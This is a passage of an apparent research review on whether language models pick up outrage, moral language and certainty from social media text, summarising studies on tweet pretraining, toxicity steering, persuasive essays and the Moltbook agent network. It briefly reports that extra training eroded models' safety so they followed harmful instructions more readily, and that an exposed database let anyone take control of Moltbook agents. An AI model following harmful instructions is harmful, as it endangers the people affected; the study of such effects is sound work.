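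Experiments with real posts have varied other things, and an early one varied political leaning. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news and Reddit posts from the left, the centre and the right. The models' responses to a political questionnaire generally moved towards the politics of the text, though most of the shifts were small. So partisan posts can change which opinions a model endorses, which is separate from its tone.

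### Popular short tweets against ignored long ones

"Brain rot" is slang for the mental dulling that people blame on trivial online content. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether something similar happens to language models by continuing the pretraining of four instruction-tuned models on tweets from 2021 to 2023. The models were Meta's Llama 3 8B and three smaller Qwen models.

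The team divided the tweets in two ways. The engagement split compared short, popular tweets with long, ignored ones. The short tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, which put them in about the top 3 per cent for popularity. The long ones had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the content split, GPT-4o-mini labelled tweets as junk if they contained material such as conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about an enviable lifestyle, and as high quality if they were informative or well reasoned. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76 per cent of the time.

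Each training set had about 1.2 million tokens, and training made three passes through it. This extra next-word training damaged the models' ability to follow instructions, so they were then instruction-tuned on 5,000 examples. For a fair comparison, a version of Llama that had not been trained on tweets got the same instruction tuning.

One of the tests that followed was TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test. It describes a concrete situation, offers several responses and gives each trait a score from 0 to 100. These are Llama's scores under the engagement split:

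| Training text | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets | 33.5 | 2.2 | 75.6 |
| Long, ignored tweets only | 21.9 | 39.7 | 75.3 |
| 20% short, popular tweets | 21.8 | 39.3 | 75.0 |
| 50% short, popular tweets | 24.0 | 29.4 | 68.0 |
| 80% short, popular tweets | 28.3 | 74.1 | 66.8 |
| Short, popular tweets only | 47.0 | 75.7 | 64.3 |

The psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 with the popular tweets. But it also rose to 39.7 with the long tweets that nobody had liked or shared, which were meant to be the harmless comparison. About half of the rise therefore occurred even without the popular tweets.

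Training on popular tweets raised the narcissism score by 13.5 points compared with training on no tweets. Training on ignored tweets lowered it, so the gap between popular and ignored tweets was 25 points. The comparison is clearest for agreeableness. Ignored tweets left that score almost unchanged, so popular tweets lowered it by about 11 points against either baseline.

Agreeableness also fell fairly steadily as the share of popular tweets rose. Psychopathy instead dropped by 10 points when popular tweets made up half of the text, then jumped by 45 points at 80 per cent. We would expect a smoother rise if each increase in popular tweets added a little more of the trait. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of the unevenness.

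The other three models changed much less. The table gives each score after the ignored tweets, followed by the score after the popular ones.

| Model | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9 → 47.0 | 39.7 → 75.7 | 75.3 → 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2 → 13.3 | 0.3 → 1.1 | 84.7 → 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.9 → 30.0 | 4.4 → 12.2 | 75.1 → 72.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.0 → 19.9 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 81.8 → 79.2 |

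Psychopathy rose and agreeableness fell in all four models, so the direction of the changes seems fairly reliable, but their size varied by model. Llama's scores are the most extreme, so they don't represent the whole group. Qwen2.5 7B is nearly as large as Llama and went through the same training, yet its psychopathy score rose by less than one point.

### From personality scores to moral tone

None of these scores measures outrage or certainty. TRAIT records which response a model picks, not the words it would use to answer a question. Higher psychopathy may even mean less outrage, because a callous answer about the shelter dog would be "it's only an animal", and someone who believes that would have little reason to be angry.

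Xing and colleagues used a classifier to score anger in the training tweets on a scale from 0 to 1. The popular tweets averaged 0.016 and the ignored ones 0.003. Both averages are very low, though the first is about five times the second. Selecting for popularity produced a slightly angrier collection, but most of the tweets in it probably contained no anger.

The content split gives a reason to doubt that anger explains the personality scores. Its junk tweets were about as angry as the popular ones (0.013) and about as toxic (0.054 against 0.052). But Llama was more agreeable after training on junk tweets than on high-quality ones, at 82.0 against 70.6, and slightly less narcissistic. Only psychopathy moved in the expected direction, rising from 25.8 to 46.1. If angry text simply made models disagreeable, both splits should have lowered agreeableness. The popular tweets contained more negative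 sentiment and more uses of "I" than their comparison tweets. Xing and colleagues list these differences as possible explanations but don't claim to have shown that either is the cause.

Another result from the same experiment may bear on certainty. When Xing and colleagues asked models to think step by step about school science questions, the Llama trained on popular short tweets often went straight to an answer, and about three quarters of its wrong answers contained no reasoning. A model that leaves out its reasoning on science questions might also leave out the other side of a moral question, and so give the calm, absolute verdict on the shelter instead of the hedged one. Nobody has tested this, and a bare multiple-choice answer is not the same as a confident moral judgement.

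### Popularity, length and tweets in general

The engagement split varies both length and popularity, so Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on tweets chosen only for length and on tweets chosen only for popularity. The numbers below are the changes in score when the team replaced the comparison tweets with tweets that were short, popular, or both. On the last test, a higher score means the model follows harmful instructions more readily.

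| Test | Short | Popular | Short and popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, step by step | −10.0 | −16.6 | −14.9 |
| Finding information in long documents | −16.9 | −13.7 | −18.7 |
| Harmful instructions | +28.6 | +6.4 | +20.8 |

The popularity of the training tweets harmed reasoning more than their shortness did, but shortness harmed safety far more. Popularity is hardly related to length in these tweets, so it must reflect something else in the text that affects reasoning. The team didn't run the personality test on these models, so we can't tell whether Llama's personality scores reflect what people like on Twitter or just how short the tweets are. If shortness mostly explains the scores, the result matters less for a collection like Dolma, whose minimum length would remove such posts.

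The long, ignored tweets are also an odd baseline. English prose averages roughly four characters per token, so a full 280-character tweet has about 70 tokens. Many tweets with more than 100 tokens are probably that long because they contain links, user names and hashtags. About one in seven of the long, ignored tweets was an exact copy of another, compared with one in twenty of the popular tweets. Some of the apparent effect of popularity may come from comparing posts written for readers with posts written by advertisers or bots.

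Xing and colleagues therefore added two more comparisons, one with randomly chosen tweets and one with C4, a public collection of filtered web pages. These are Llama's scores for following harmful instructions:

| Training text | Risk score |
|---|---|
| No extra text | 61.4 |
| Long, ignored tweets | 68.0 |
| Web pages from C4 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 88.8 |

Even training on ordinary web pages made the model less safe, which suggests that further next-word training undoes some of a model's earlier safety training whatever the text. On this test, using random tweets instead of web pages caused most of the additional drop in safety, and choosing short, popular tweets added only 5.7 points to the drop. The researchers reported no personality scores for either new comparison.

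The learning rate, which controls how much a model changes after each batch of text, also matters. Cutting it to a tenth shrank the gap on long documents between models trained on popular tweets and those trained on ignored ones from 18.7 points to 4.3. At that rate, though, the model also learned much less about the tweets.

The experiment uses very little text by pretraining standards. Dolma contains about 70,000 times as many tokens from Reddit, but mixes them into three trillion tokens of other writing, whereas the extra pretraining in this experiment used only tweets. Xing and colleagues say that their proportions are experimental doses, not estimates of what real training data contains. Their results are most relevant to a developer who updates a finished model with new posts, and are a poor guide to what happens when posts make up 3 per cent of the original mixture.

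### How far more training undid the damage

Xing and colleagues next tried to repair the Llama model trained only on short, popular tweets. In one attempt, they increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets contained. In others, they continued the model's pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens from C4 or up to 1.2 million tokens of the long, ignored tweets, then instruction-tuned it.

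Instruction tuning helped more than either kind of clean text, but the best repaired model was still 17.3 points worse than the original on science questions, 9 points worse on long documents and 17.4 points worse on harmful instructions.

That is evidence that later training does not always remove the effects of earlier training. It is weaker evidence that the damage is permanent, because the 50,000 examples were general requests and answers, chosen not to resemble the tests. Developers of commercial models use far more data and target specific faults. The repair tests also left out personality, so it is unknown whether Llama's psychopathy score would have returned to 2.2.

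### Why toxic text can make toxicity easier to remove

Some developers filter toxic text out of their data because they expect a model to reproduce it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering is still a good choice when the model will be trained further. They trained small models from scratch, using the design of Ai2's OLMo with about a billion parameters. Each model got the same amount of text from C4. The researchers then added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, in steps of 5 per cent from none to 25 per cent. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

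Their explanation starts from how a model stores what it has learned. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature of the text, such as toxicity, often corresponds to a direction in that space. The more toxic the text, the further the point lies in that direction. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for feature *i* as

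entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other features *j*

where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them.

If the direction for toxicity lies at 60 degrees to the direction for informal language, their overlap is 0.5. Pushing the model two units away from toxicity then also pushes it one unit away from informality, and it starts to sound stiff. At 80 degrees the overlap is only 0.17, and the same push moves the model about a third of a unit away from informality. We can therefore push much harder against toxicity before noticeably changing other traits.

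In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature with few training examples was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples made it less entangled. Similarly, if a language model is trained on little toxic text, its representation of toxicity may overlap with those of more common features.

To check this in the larger models, the team trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of the models' internal components. When the models' training data included 4chan text, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate on average, but more of the components yielded very accurate classifiers, which mattered more for the next step.

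The team then tried four ways of making the models less toxic. The first was to put a request for respectful output before the text. The second and third were standard training methods, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. The fourth, called steering, pushes the numbers inside the model away from the direction for toxicity as it writes. The table shows how toxic the output was, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the models continued two sets of opening passages.

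| | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Request for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

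Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The benefit was largest when 4chan made up around 10 to 15 per cent of the training text, and shrank at higher percentages.

Strong steering made the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its average penalty rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that it gave the correct next token about half as much probability as before (e^−0.61 ≈ 0.54). Weak steering raised the penalty only to 2.65 and still removed most of the toxicity on the first set of passages.

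For the inheritance hypothesis, this means that a model's training text doesn't by itself determine how the finished assistant sounds. A model could train on more outrage and still express less of it if developers try to remove it. If they don't try, the first row of the table applies, and more exposure leads to more of the trait.

It is uncertain whether outrage would behave like toxicity. The toxicity scores come from Perspective, a Google tool that rates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion, and a slur can score high without expressing any moral complaint. Some evidence suggests that models represent moral matters separately enough for steering to be possible. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pretraining alone gives models distinct directions for five kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty. But those directions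 reflect which value is at stake, and a furious post and a hedged one about the same incident may involve the same value.

The argument applies less well to certainty. Toxicity is rare in filtered web pages, so adding 4chan text gives a model many examples it would otherwise lack. But confident and hedged statements are both common in almost any large collection of text. A model's training data probably contains enough of each already, and adding more confident-sounding posts would do little to help the model distinguish the two kinds of statement.

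### Models that write posts

Developers can also use posts as the sample answers in supervised fine-tuning. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four models on either 800 or 2,000 tweets. Each request described a topic and a stance, and the answer was a real tweet that matched both. The training tweets covered random subjects. They then had the models write tweets about 11 controversial subjects, including abortion, Brexit and #MeToo, and compared the results with 11,000 tweets by people.

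Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o used offensive words less than half as often as people did, but afterwards it used them equally often. It also began to swear at about the human rate, although the training tweets had been mild enough to pass OpenAI's content filter. Fine-tuning reduced its use of possibility modals (verbs such as "may" and "might") from about 50% above the human rate to slightly below it.

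A few hundred tweets were enough to make the model's tweets ruder and, by this one measure, less hedged. The measure is rough because it also counts "can", which expresses no doubt in a phrase like "I can't believe this". The differences were small, and other features, such as emojis and length, changed far more.

Dawkins and colleagues had asked the models for tweets in a casual style, though. People who tried to tell the fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets from real ones were right only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. This shows that the model could imitate tweets well, but the study didn't check whether the rudeness carried over to answers to ordinary questions.

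*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of popularity. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 10 per cent of comments with the most likes and another on randomly chosen comments. They then estimated how many likes each generated comment would get by looking up the likes on the most similar real comment. The estimates averaged 7.25 likes for the first model and 2.20 for the second, so models seem able to learn what makes a comment popular on a platform. Emotional comments tended to get more likes in the same data, so emotion may be part of what the first model learned, but the researchers didn't compare the tone of the two models' comments.

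The best hint that tone can carry over to a task where it is unwelcome comes from work on counterspeech, which means replies that challenge abusive comments or try to calm the discussion. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 on about 7,500 pairs of comments and replies from five political communities on Reddit, so that its counterspeech would fit in there. Its replies fitted in partly because they became more toxic. Their average toxicity rose from 0.06 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to a rough calculation from the published regression.

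Toxicity also rose when Cima and colleagues fine-tuned the model on counterspeech, so the tone of Reddit's political arguments can't fully explain the increase. With 500 carefully edited examples, toxicity rose to 0.12 by the same calculation. With replies that people had written to discourage hate speech on Reddit, it rose to 0.28, higher than with the political arguments. Some of the increase may come from replies that repeat the offensive words they object to. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the effects of earlier training, as Xing and colleagues found with ordinary web pages.

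## How much moral and emotional language models produce

Experiments with training data show how social media posts can affect a model, but the assistants people use have gone through several more stages of training. If these assistants had kept the tone of social media, their text should contain about as much moral emotion and anger as people's posts.

Many researchers in this area classify moral language using moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. It groups moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each with an opposite, such as harm for care and cheating for fairness. A post that calls an animal shelter cruel appeals to care, and one that says a dog deserved a second chance appeals to fairness. The foundations describe which moral concerns a text expresses but don't measure how much anger it expresses.

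### Moral words in persuasive arguments

*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compared arguments written by people with arguments written by Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model. The arguments came from an Anthropic experiment on persuasion and covered 56 claims, such as that companies should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. Claude wrote each argument in about 250 words under one of four instructions: make a compelling case, use an expert's rhetoric with emotional appeal, use sound logic, or argue with permission to invent facts.

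| Average per argument | Claude 3 Opus | People |
|---|---|---|
| All moral words | 12.09 | 9.91 |
| Words for virtues, such as care and fairness | 8.66 | 7.32 |
| Words for vices, such as harm and cheating | 3.43 | 2.60 |
| Positive minus negative sentiment | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Claude used 22 per cent more moral words than people did. It used more under all four instructions, including the one to use logic, so the instruction to appeal to emotion can't explain the difference.

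The measure in the last row adds points for positive words and subtracts them for negative ones, so an argument full of both praise and condemnation can score the same as one with neither. Carrasco-Farré concludes from this row that the two sets of arguments were equally emotional, but they had the same balance of positive and negative words and may still have differed in how much emotional language they used.

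Some of the differences in single words are large. "Suffering" appears 111 times in Claude's arguments and 9 times in people's, and "dignity" appears 60 times in Claude's and 9 times in people's. People more often used "love" and more often named particular wrongs, such as "racism", "bullying" and "scams".

The comparison seems to count each argument three times, probably once for each participant who read it. All the word counts in the paper are multiples of three, and 56 claims with four instructions make 224 arguments, exactly a third of the 672 entries for Claude. Repeats don't change the averages, but they make the differences look more certain than they are. A rough correction widens the margin of error on the overall difference of 2.18 words from 0.74 to about 1.3. The overall difference is still larger than its margin of error, but the smaller difference for care words alone is not.

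The scores are also totals per argument and aren't adjusted for length, so longer arguments would score higher. The word list also includes words like "protect" and "law", which are moral but not especially emotional. On Twitter, such words had almost no effect on sharing. We therefore can't conclude from these scores that Claude favours the wording that spreads on Twitter.

### Rewriting and continuing other people's texts

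People also use assistants to edit their own writing, which could change its moral tone without their noticing. Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* with 12 open models, including four that other developers had altered to stop them refusing requests. The models revised, rewrote or continued 20,980 texts from Twitter, Reddit and the news. Human annotators had found moral content in half of them and none in the rest.

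A classifier gave each text a score *x* between 0 and 1 for each of the five foundations, before and after the change. The researchers then calculated

φ(x) = x + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5)))

moral shift = the average over the five foundations of φ(x after) − φ(x before)

The second part of φ adds as much as half a point as a score passes the midpoint, above which the classifier counts a foundation as present. If one foundation's score goes from 0 to 1 and the other four stay the same, the moral shift is about 0.30. The table shows the lowest and highest averages among the 12 models.

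| Instruction | Revise | Rewrite | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of morality | −0.03 to 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.22 to 0.45 |
| Emphasise any moral content | 0.18 to 0.85 | 0.19 to 0.72 | 0.09 to 1.11 |
| Weaken one named foundation | −0.21 to 0.06 | −0.21 to 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.62 |

Ordinary editing left the overall amount of moral content almost unchanged. If someone asks one of these models to polish an angry post, the edited version should have about as much moral content as the original, although the balance between care, fairness and other moral concerns may change a little.

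When the models continued a text, they added the equivalent of about one more moral foundation. Ten of the 12 models raised the overall moral score even when instructed to continue the text with less of a particular foundation. The models also tended to overdo the request for emphasis, often adding moral content to neutral texts even though they were instructed to return a text unchanged if they found nothing moral in it.

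These results don't show that models moralise more than people do, because there are no human continuations of the same texts to compare them with. A continuation can also introduce new ideas, and half of the texts started with little or no moral content, so their scores could hardly fall.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, studied emotion in a similar task. They gave 23,100 tweets and Reddit texts about climate change to Claude 3.5 Haiku and three open models, which either replied to each text or continued it. A classifier then labelled the human and model texts as angry, disgusted, fearful, sad, joyful, surprised or neutral. All four models wrote with less emotional intensity than the people had, and tended to follow negative emotions with neutral or positive ones. For continuations, the models were told to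 write as the author of the original text, but only 34 per cent of the continuations that Google's Gemma wrote for angry texts were angry.

Some of that drop would occur with human writers too. A classifier mislabels some calm posts as angry, and it is unlikely to make the same mistake on the continuation. People who answer an angry stranger may also be calmer than the stranger, but Xu and colleagues compared the models' replies with the original posts, not with human replies. Neither problem easily explains why the models' text was less intense overall when they continued posts as the author.

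Together, the two studies suggest that a model continuing a post tends to keep the post's moral subject but not its anger. It might follow the furious post about the dog with "Every animal deserves compassion, and shelters have a duty to explain decisions like this one." But the studies used different models and texts, and neither measured both moral content and anger in the same continuations.

### Differences between developers

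In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six developers 116 short descriptions of behaviour, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. The models rated how wrong each behaviour was from 0 to 4 and could add a comment explaining the rating. On average, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than a representative sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently.

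Those ratings show a difference in moral opinions. Kirgis also compared vocabulary, by measuring how close in meaning the words in each comment were to words for the virtues and vices of each foundation. SpacexAI's models used the language of care and fairness less than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did. The human data consist only of ratings, so they can't show which models' vocabulary is closest to people's.

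These results are not enough to blame the X posts that SpacexAI lists in its training data for Grok 4.5. The sample contained only two Grok models, both much older than Grok 4.5, and using fewer words about care and fairness is not the same as sounding angry. Kirgis notes that the differences between developers would be consistent with differences in later training, but that the experiment can't show at which stage they arose.

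### Emotion ratings in a punishment game

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest-sounding evidence of anger in models. It uses a game in which one player divides 30 points between themselves and someone else. An observer, who has 10 points and nothing to gain, can spend up to 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The study compared 1,017 people in the observer's role with 4,068 simulated players run by GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Before deciding, each observer rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were on scales from −100 to +100.

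After unfair splits, the models gave more unpleasant ratings than people did, with gaps ranging from 19 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 48 for DeepSeek-R1. The models also punished more often. People punished more as the split became more unequal, but the models punished a 16 to 14 split almost as often as a 20 to 10 split.

GPT-3.5's ratings are hard to interpret because they were also 46 points more negative than people's after fair splits. The other three models gave more pleasant ratings than people did after these splits, so their ratings did at least respond to fairness.

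The game includes all three parts of moral outrage: a violation, a bad feeling and a wish to punish. But the researchers prompted the last two by asking the model about its feelings and offering it a way to punish. In an ordinary answer about the shelter, a model would have to bring up anger and blame on its own. The ratings also can't distinguish anger from fear, since both are unpleasant and intense.

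The size of the gap is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues gave each simulated player a persona, so a rating may be the model's estimate of what such a person would report. The human observers may also not have cared much about a few points.

In a second study, observers who decided without first rating their emotions punished less often than those who rated them. The difference was larger for three of the four models than for people. Users rarely ask an assistant to rate its feelings before it answers, so the game probably overstates how much emotion would affect an ordinary reply.

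Liu and colleagues compared the wording of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with that of people's explanations of their choices. The model used relatively more terms about emotion, and people used relatively more about fairness. This is weak evidence of an emotional style, because the game included emotion ratings, which had drawn R1's attention to emotion.

### A social network of AI agents

Moltbook, a site much like Reddit, opened in January 2026 for AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act online. The agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. If models had inherited the way outrage spreads among people, the same pattern might show up there.

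Feng, Huang and colleagues (*MoltNet*, 2026) collected more than a million posts and three million comments from the first month of activity on a site where AI agents post. They used an OpenAI model to label the emotions in these and in a collection of text from Reddit. Anger was much more common on Reddit, especially in comments, while the agents expressed more joy and trust. Open hostility towards another participant was about equally common in posts on the two sites, but much rarer in the agents' comments than in Reddit comments.

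Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, studied nearly 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from the site's first hundred days. Negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones. The researchers then looked at the sentiment of the replies:

| Text that the reply answers | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
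|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Negative, with replies shuffled at random | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

Ben Chaabane and colleagues found that most replies to negative text were neutral, so they describe the main pattern as "negative attention followed by local neutralisation". Feng and colleagues instead describe conflict as contagious. In their study, the share of hostile comments rose from 3.6 per cent to 13.7 per cent when the post was hostile, and from 11.1 per cent to 25.9 per cent when the first comment was hostile.

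The last row of the table helps to reconcile the two. Replies to negative text were neutral about as often as if they had been assigned at random, so neutral replies are common on Moltbook in general and aren't a special response to negativity. Negative replies were about one and a half times as common as chance would predict. In both studies, negative or hostile text makes a reply of the same kind more likely, but most replies are still of another kind. The increase is larger for hostility, perhaps because that label is narrower and excludes negative text that attacks no one, such as an agent's complaint about a software bug.

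Neither study shows that hostile text causes hostile replies, since some topics may provoke both. A few very active agents also account for part of the pattern. When Ben chaabane and colleagues removed the most active tenth of agents, the share of negative replies to negative text fell from 29.7 to 23.5 per cent.

Spam may exaggerate the attention that negative posts get. Feng and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the posts in their data were automated entries for a token-trading scheme. A sentiment classifier would probably label these neutral, and other agents had little reason to answer them. But positive posts received even fewer comments than neutral ones, so spam is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

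There is little evidence that agents learn what to post from votes, the way people seem to learn from likes. Among the most popular agents, about 60 per cent of posts came after the agent's most upvoted one, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a response to reward. But the figure was only about 35 per cent for less popular agents, and if the top post came at a random point in an agent's history, we would expect nearly half of the agent's posts to come after it. Feng and colleagues didn't examine whether upvotes made later posts angrier.

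Moltbook is also a poor record of what models do when left alone. According to Feng and colleagues, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of activity to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, and found that people had started many of the viral episodes. It also cites a report that an exposed database had let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Some of the hostility and some of the restraint may therefore have come from people.

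Outrage also had few chances to spread among the agents, since about two thirds of the posts in the first month received no comments. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) compares the site to a broadcasting forum, where agents post but barely interact, and attributes their agreeable tone to preference tuning. It also notes that developers routinely collect social media text from the web without checking who or what wrote it. Future models may therefore train on the agents' posts along with people's.

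### How annotation errors affect the comparisons

Most of these results depend on software that classifies text as moral or angry. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) tested how well language models do this on 17,885 Reddit comments labelled by trained annotators. The three Claude models found moral content in 37 to 47 per cent of the comments in which no annotator had seen any, and the two OpenAI models did so in 20 to 24 per cent. But all five models missed many of the cases that annotators had marked as expressing a particular moral foundation.

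The same researchers came to a more favourable conclusion in *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), which argues that people are the ones who miss moral content. In the first study, one annotator's mark was enough for a comment to count as moral. In the second, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's reliability and, from that, the most probable true label. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the same Reddit collection:

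| Foundation | Missed by Claude, if one annotator's mark is enough | Missed by Claude, using estimated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the change probably comes from how the two methods define a correct label, though the instructions to Claude may also have differed somewhat. If only one person labels a comment as sanctity, the first method counts it as an error when Claude doesn't, while the second may discount that person's label.

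The second study estimates that, averaged over three models and three collections of text, people miss 52.7 per cent of the moral content and the models miss 19.4 per cent. The models more often find moral content that isn't there, in 16.1 per cent of cases compared with 10.1 per cent for people. An independent expert reviewed posts where the models had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and mostly agreed with the models.

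One reason for caution is that the statistical model treated each language model as another annotator, so each language model's answers helped determine the labels used to judge it. Another is that some of the disagreement concerns how much to read into a text. One comment asked whether French president Emmanuel Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". Claude marked it as expressing care because the word "dictator" implies concern for people who might be harmed. The human annotators marked nothing, and guidelines for this kind of work warn against speculating about what an author meant.

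Even in the second study, the models had no clear advantage over human annotators on the simpler question of whether a Reddit comment has any moral content. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as accurate as the average annotator, while DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the bottom. People find this question hard too, as their agreement score implies that two annotators gave the same answer only about 69 per cent of the time.

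Such errors can hide much of a real difference. Suppose that 20 per cent of posts and 40 per cent of chatbot answers have moral content, and that an annotator has Claude Sonnet 4's error rates from the first study. It would report about 46 per cent for the posts and 55 per cent for the answers, so the measured gap would be 9 points instead of 20. If the annotator instead wrongly labels tidy paragraphs as moral more often than slang, it could report a gap that doesn't exist.

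Word counts avoid this kind of over-reading, but they can be an uneven measure of moral concern. *MFTCXplain* (2025), which introduces a dataset for testing moral reasoning, cites research in which the link between people's moral vocabulary and their moral concerns varied from one moral foundation to another. Claude's extra moral words are therefore a feature of its style, and may be weak evidence of how much weight it gives to morality in its arguments.

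Greco and colleagues tried to limit such errors by using only texts for which their classifier agreed exactly with the human labels. This was true of only 13 per cent of the moral texts they started with. They checked only the original texts, so the classifier could still have made many mistakes on the models' versions.

Anger may be easier to detect than moral content, but a classifier can miss it in formal prose. A classifier trained mostly on tweets and television dialogue might label "The decision was indefensible, and those responsible should resign" as neutral, even though the writer is condemning the decision and calling for punishment. If assistants express outrage this way, the studies would underestimate it.

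### Whether models sound more moral and less angry

The evidence that models write less angrily than people do on social media is fairly good. Xu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both found this, using different models, subjects and ways of labelling emotion. Both studies may have missed polite condemnation, but it would have to be very common to cancel the difference. So even if models learn outrage from posts, little open outrage seems to appear in their ordinary text, either because the tendency was never strong or because later training suppressed it.

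The evidence that language models use more moral vocabulary is weaker. The claim holds for persuasive essays by one model from 2024 and fits how models continue other people's texts, but models show no such tendency in ordinary editing. None of these studies counted moral-emotional words, the kind that help posts spread, in assistants' everyday answers. To settle the matter, researchers could give current assistants the dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole without asking them to persuade anyone. People who don't know which responses came from assistants could then rate the answers and the human comments for moral language and anger.

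## How certain models sound in moral judgements

An assistant can write without anger and still sound very sure of itself, as in the calm verdict on the shelter dog. Studies of models' certainty seem to contradict one another, partly because "certain" can mean that a model gives a verdict at all, that it uses few hedges, or that it gives the same verdict each time.

Suppose a woman promised to drive a friend to the airport at five in the morning, then cancelled the night before because she was exhausted. The friend paid $90 for a taxi. The woman asks three assistants, five times each, whether she was wrong.

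| Typical answer | Verdict | Hedges | Result of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You were wrong to cancel. You gave your word." | Yes | None | "Wrong" three times, "not wrong" twice |
| "You were probably wrong, though driving that tired might have been dangerous." | Yes | "Probably", "might" | "Wrong" five times |
| "Offer to pay for the taxi, and tell her how tired you were." | No | None | No verdict five times |

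The assistant that sounds surest may be the one that changes its verdict when asked again, and a user who asks only once would not notice. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* distinguishes between a model's uncertainty, which researchers can estimate from how much its repeated answers differ in meaning, and the certainty people express in words.

### Whether models give a verdict

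Models rarely choose an undecided option when a task offers one. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) described pairs of patients who both needed the only available kidney but differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When people had to pick one, 17.3 per cent of their answers went against the majority. Models departed from their own usual choice in only 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of answers.

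The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in every kind of scenario, but the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

The set-up may have contributed to this. Each model could see its earlier answers, and a model that has already picked a patient several times may continue the pattern. Without that history, three of the models expressed indecision slightly more often.

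Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. None of the models flipped the coin before fine-tuning, but they did so fairly often afterwards. In more than 60 per cent of the cases where they flipped it, the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip it in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had.

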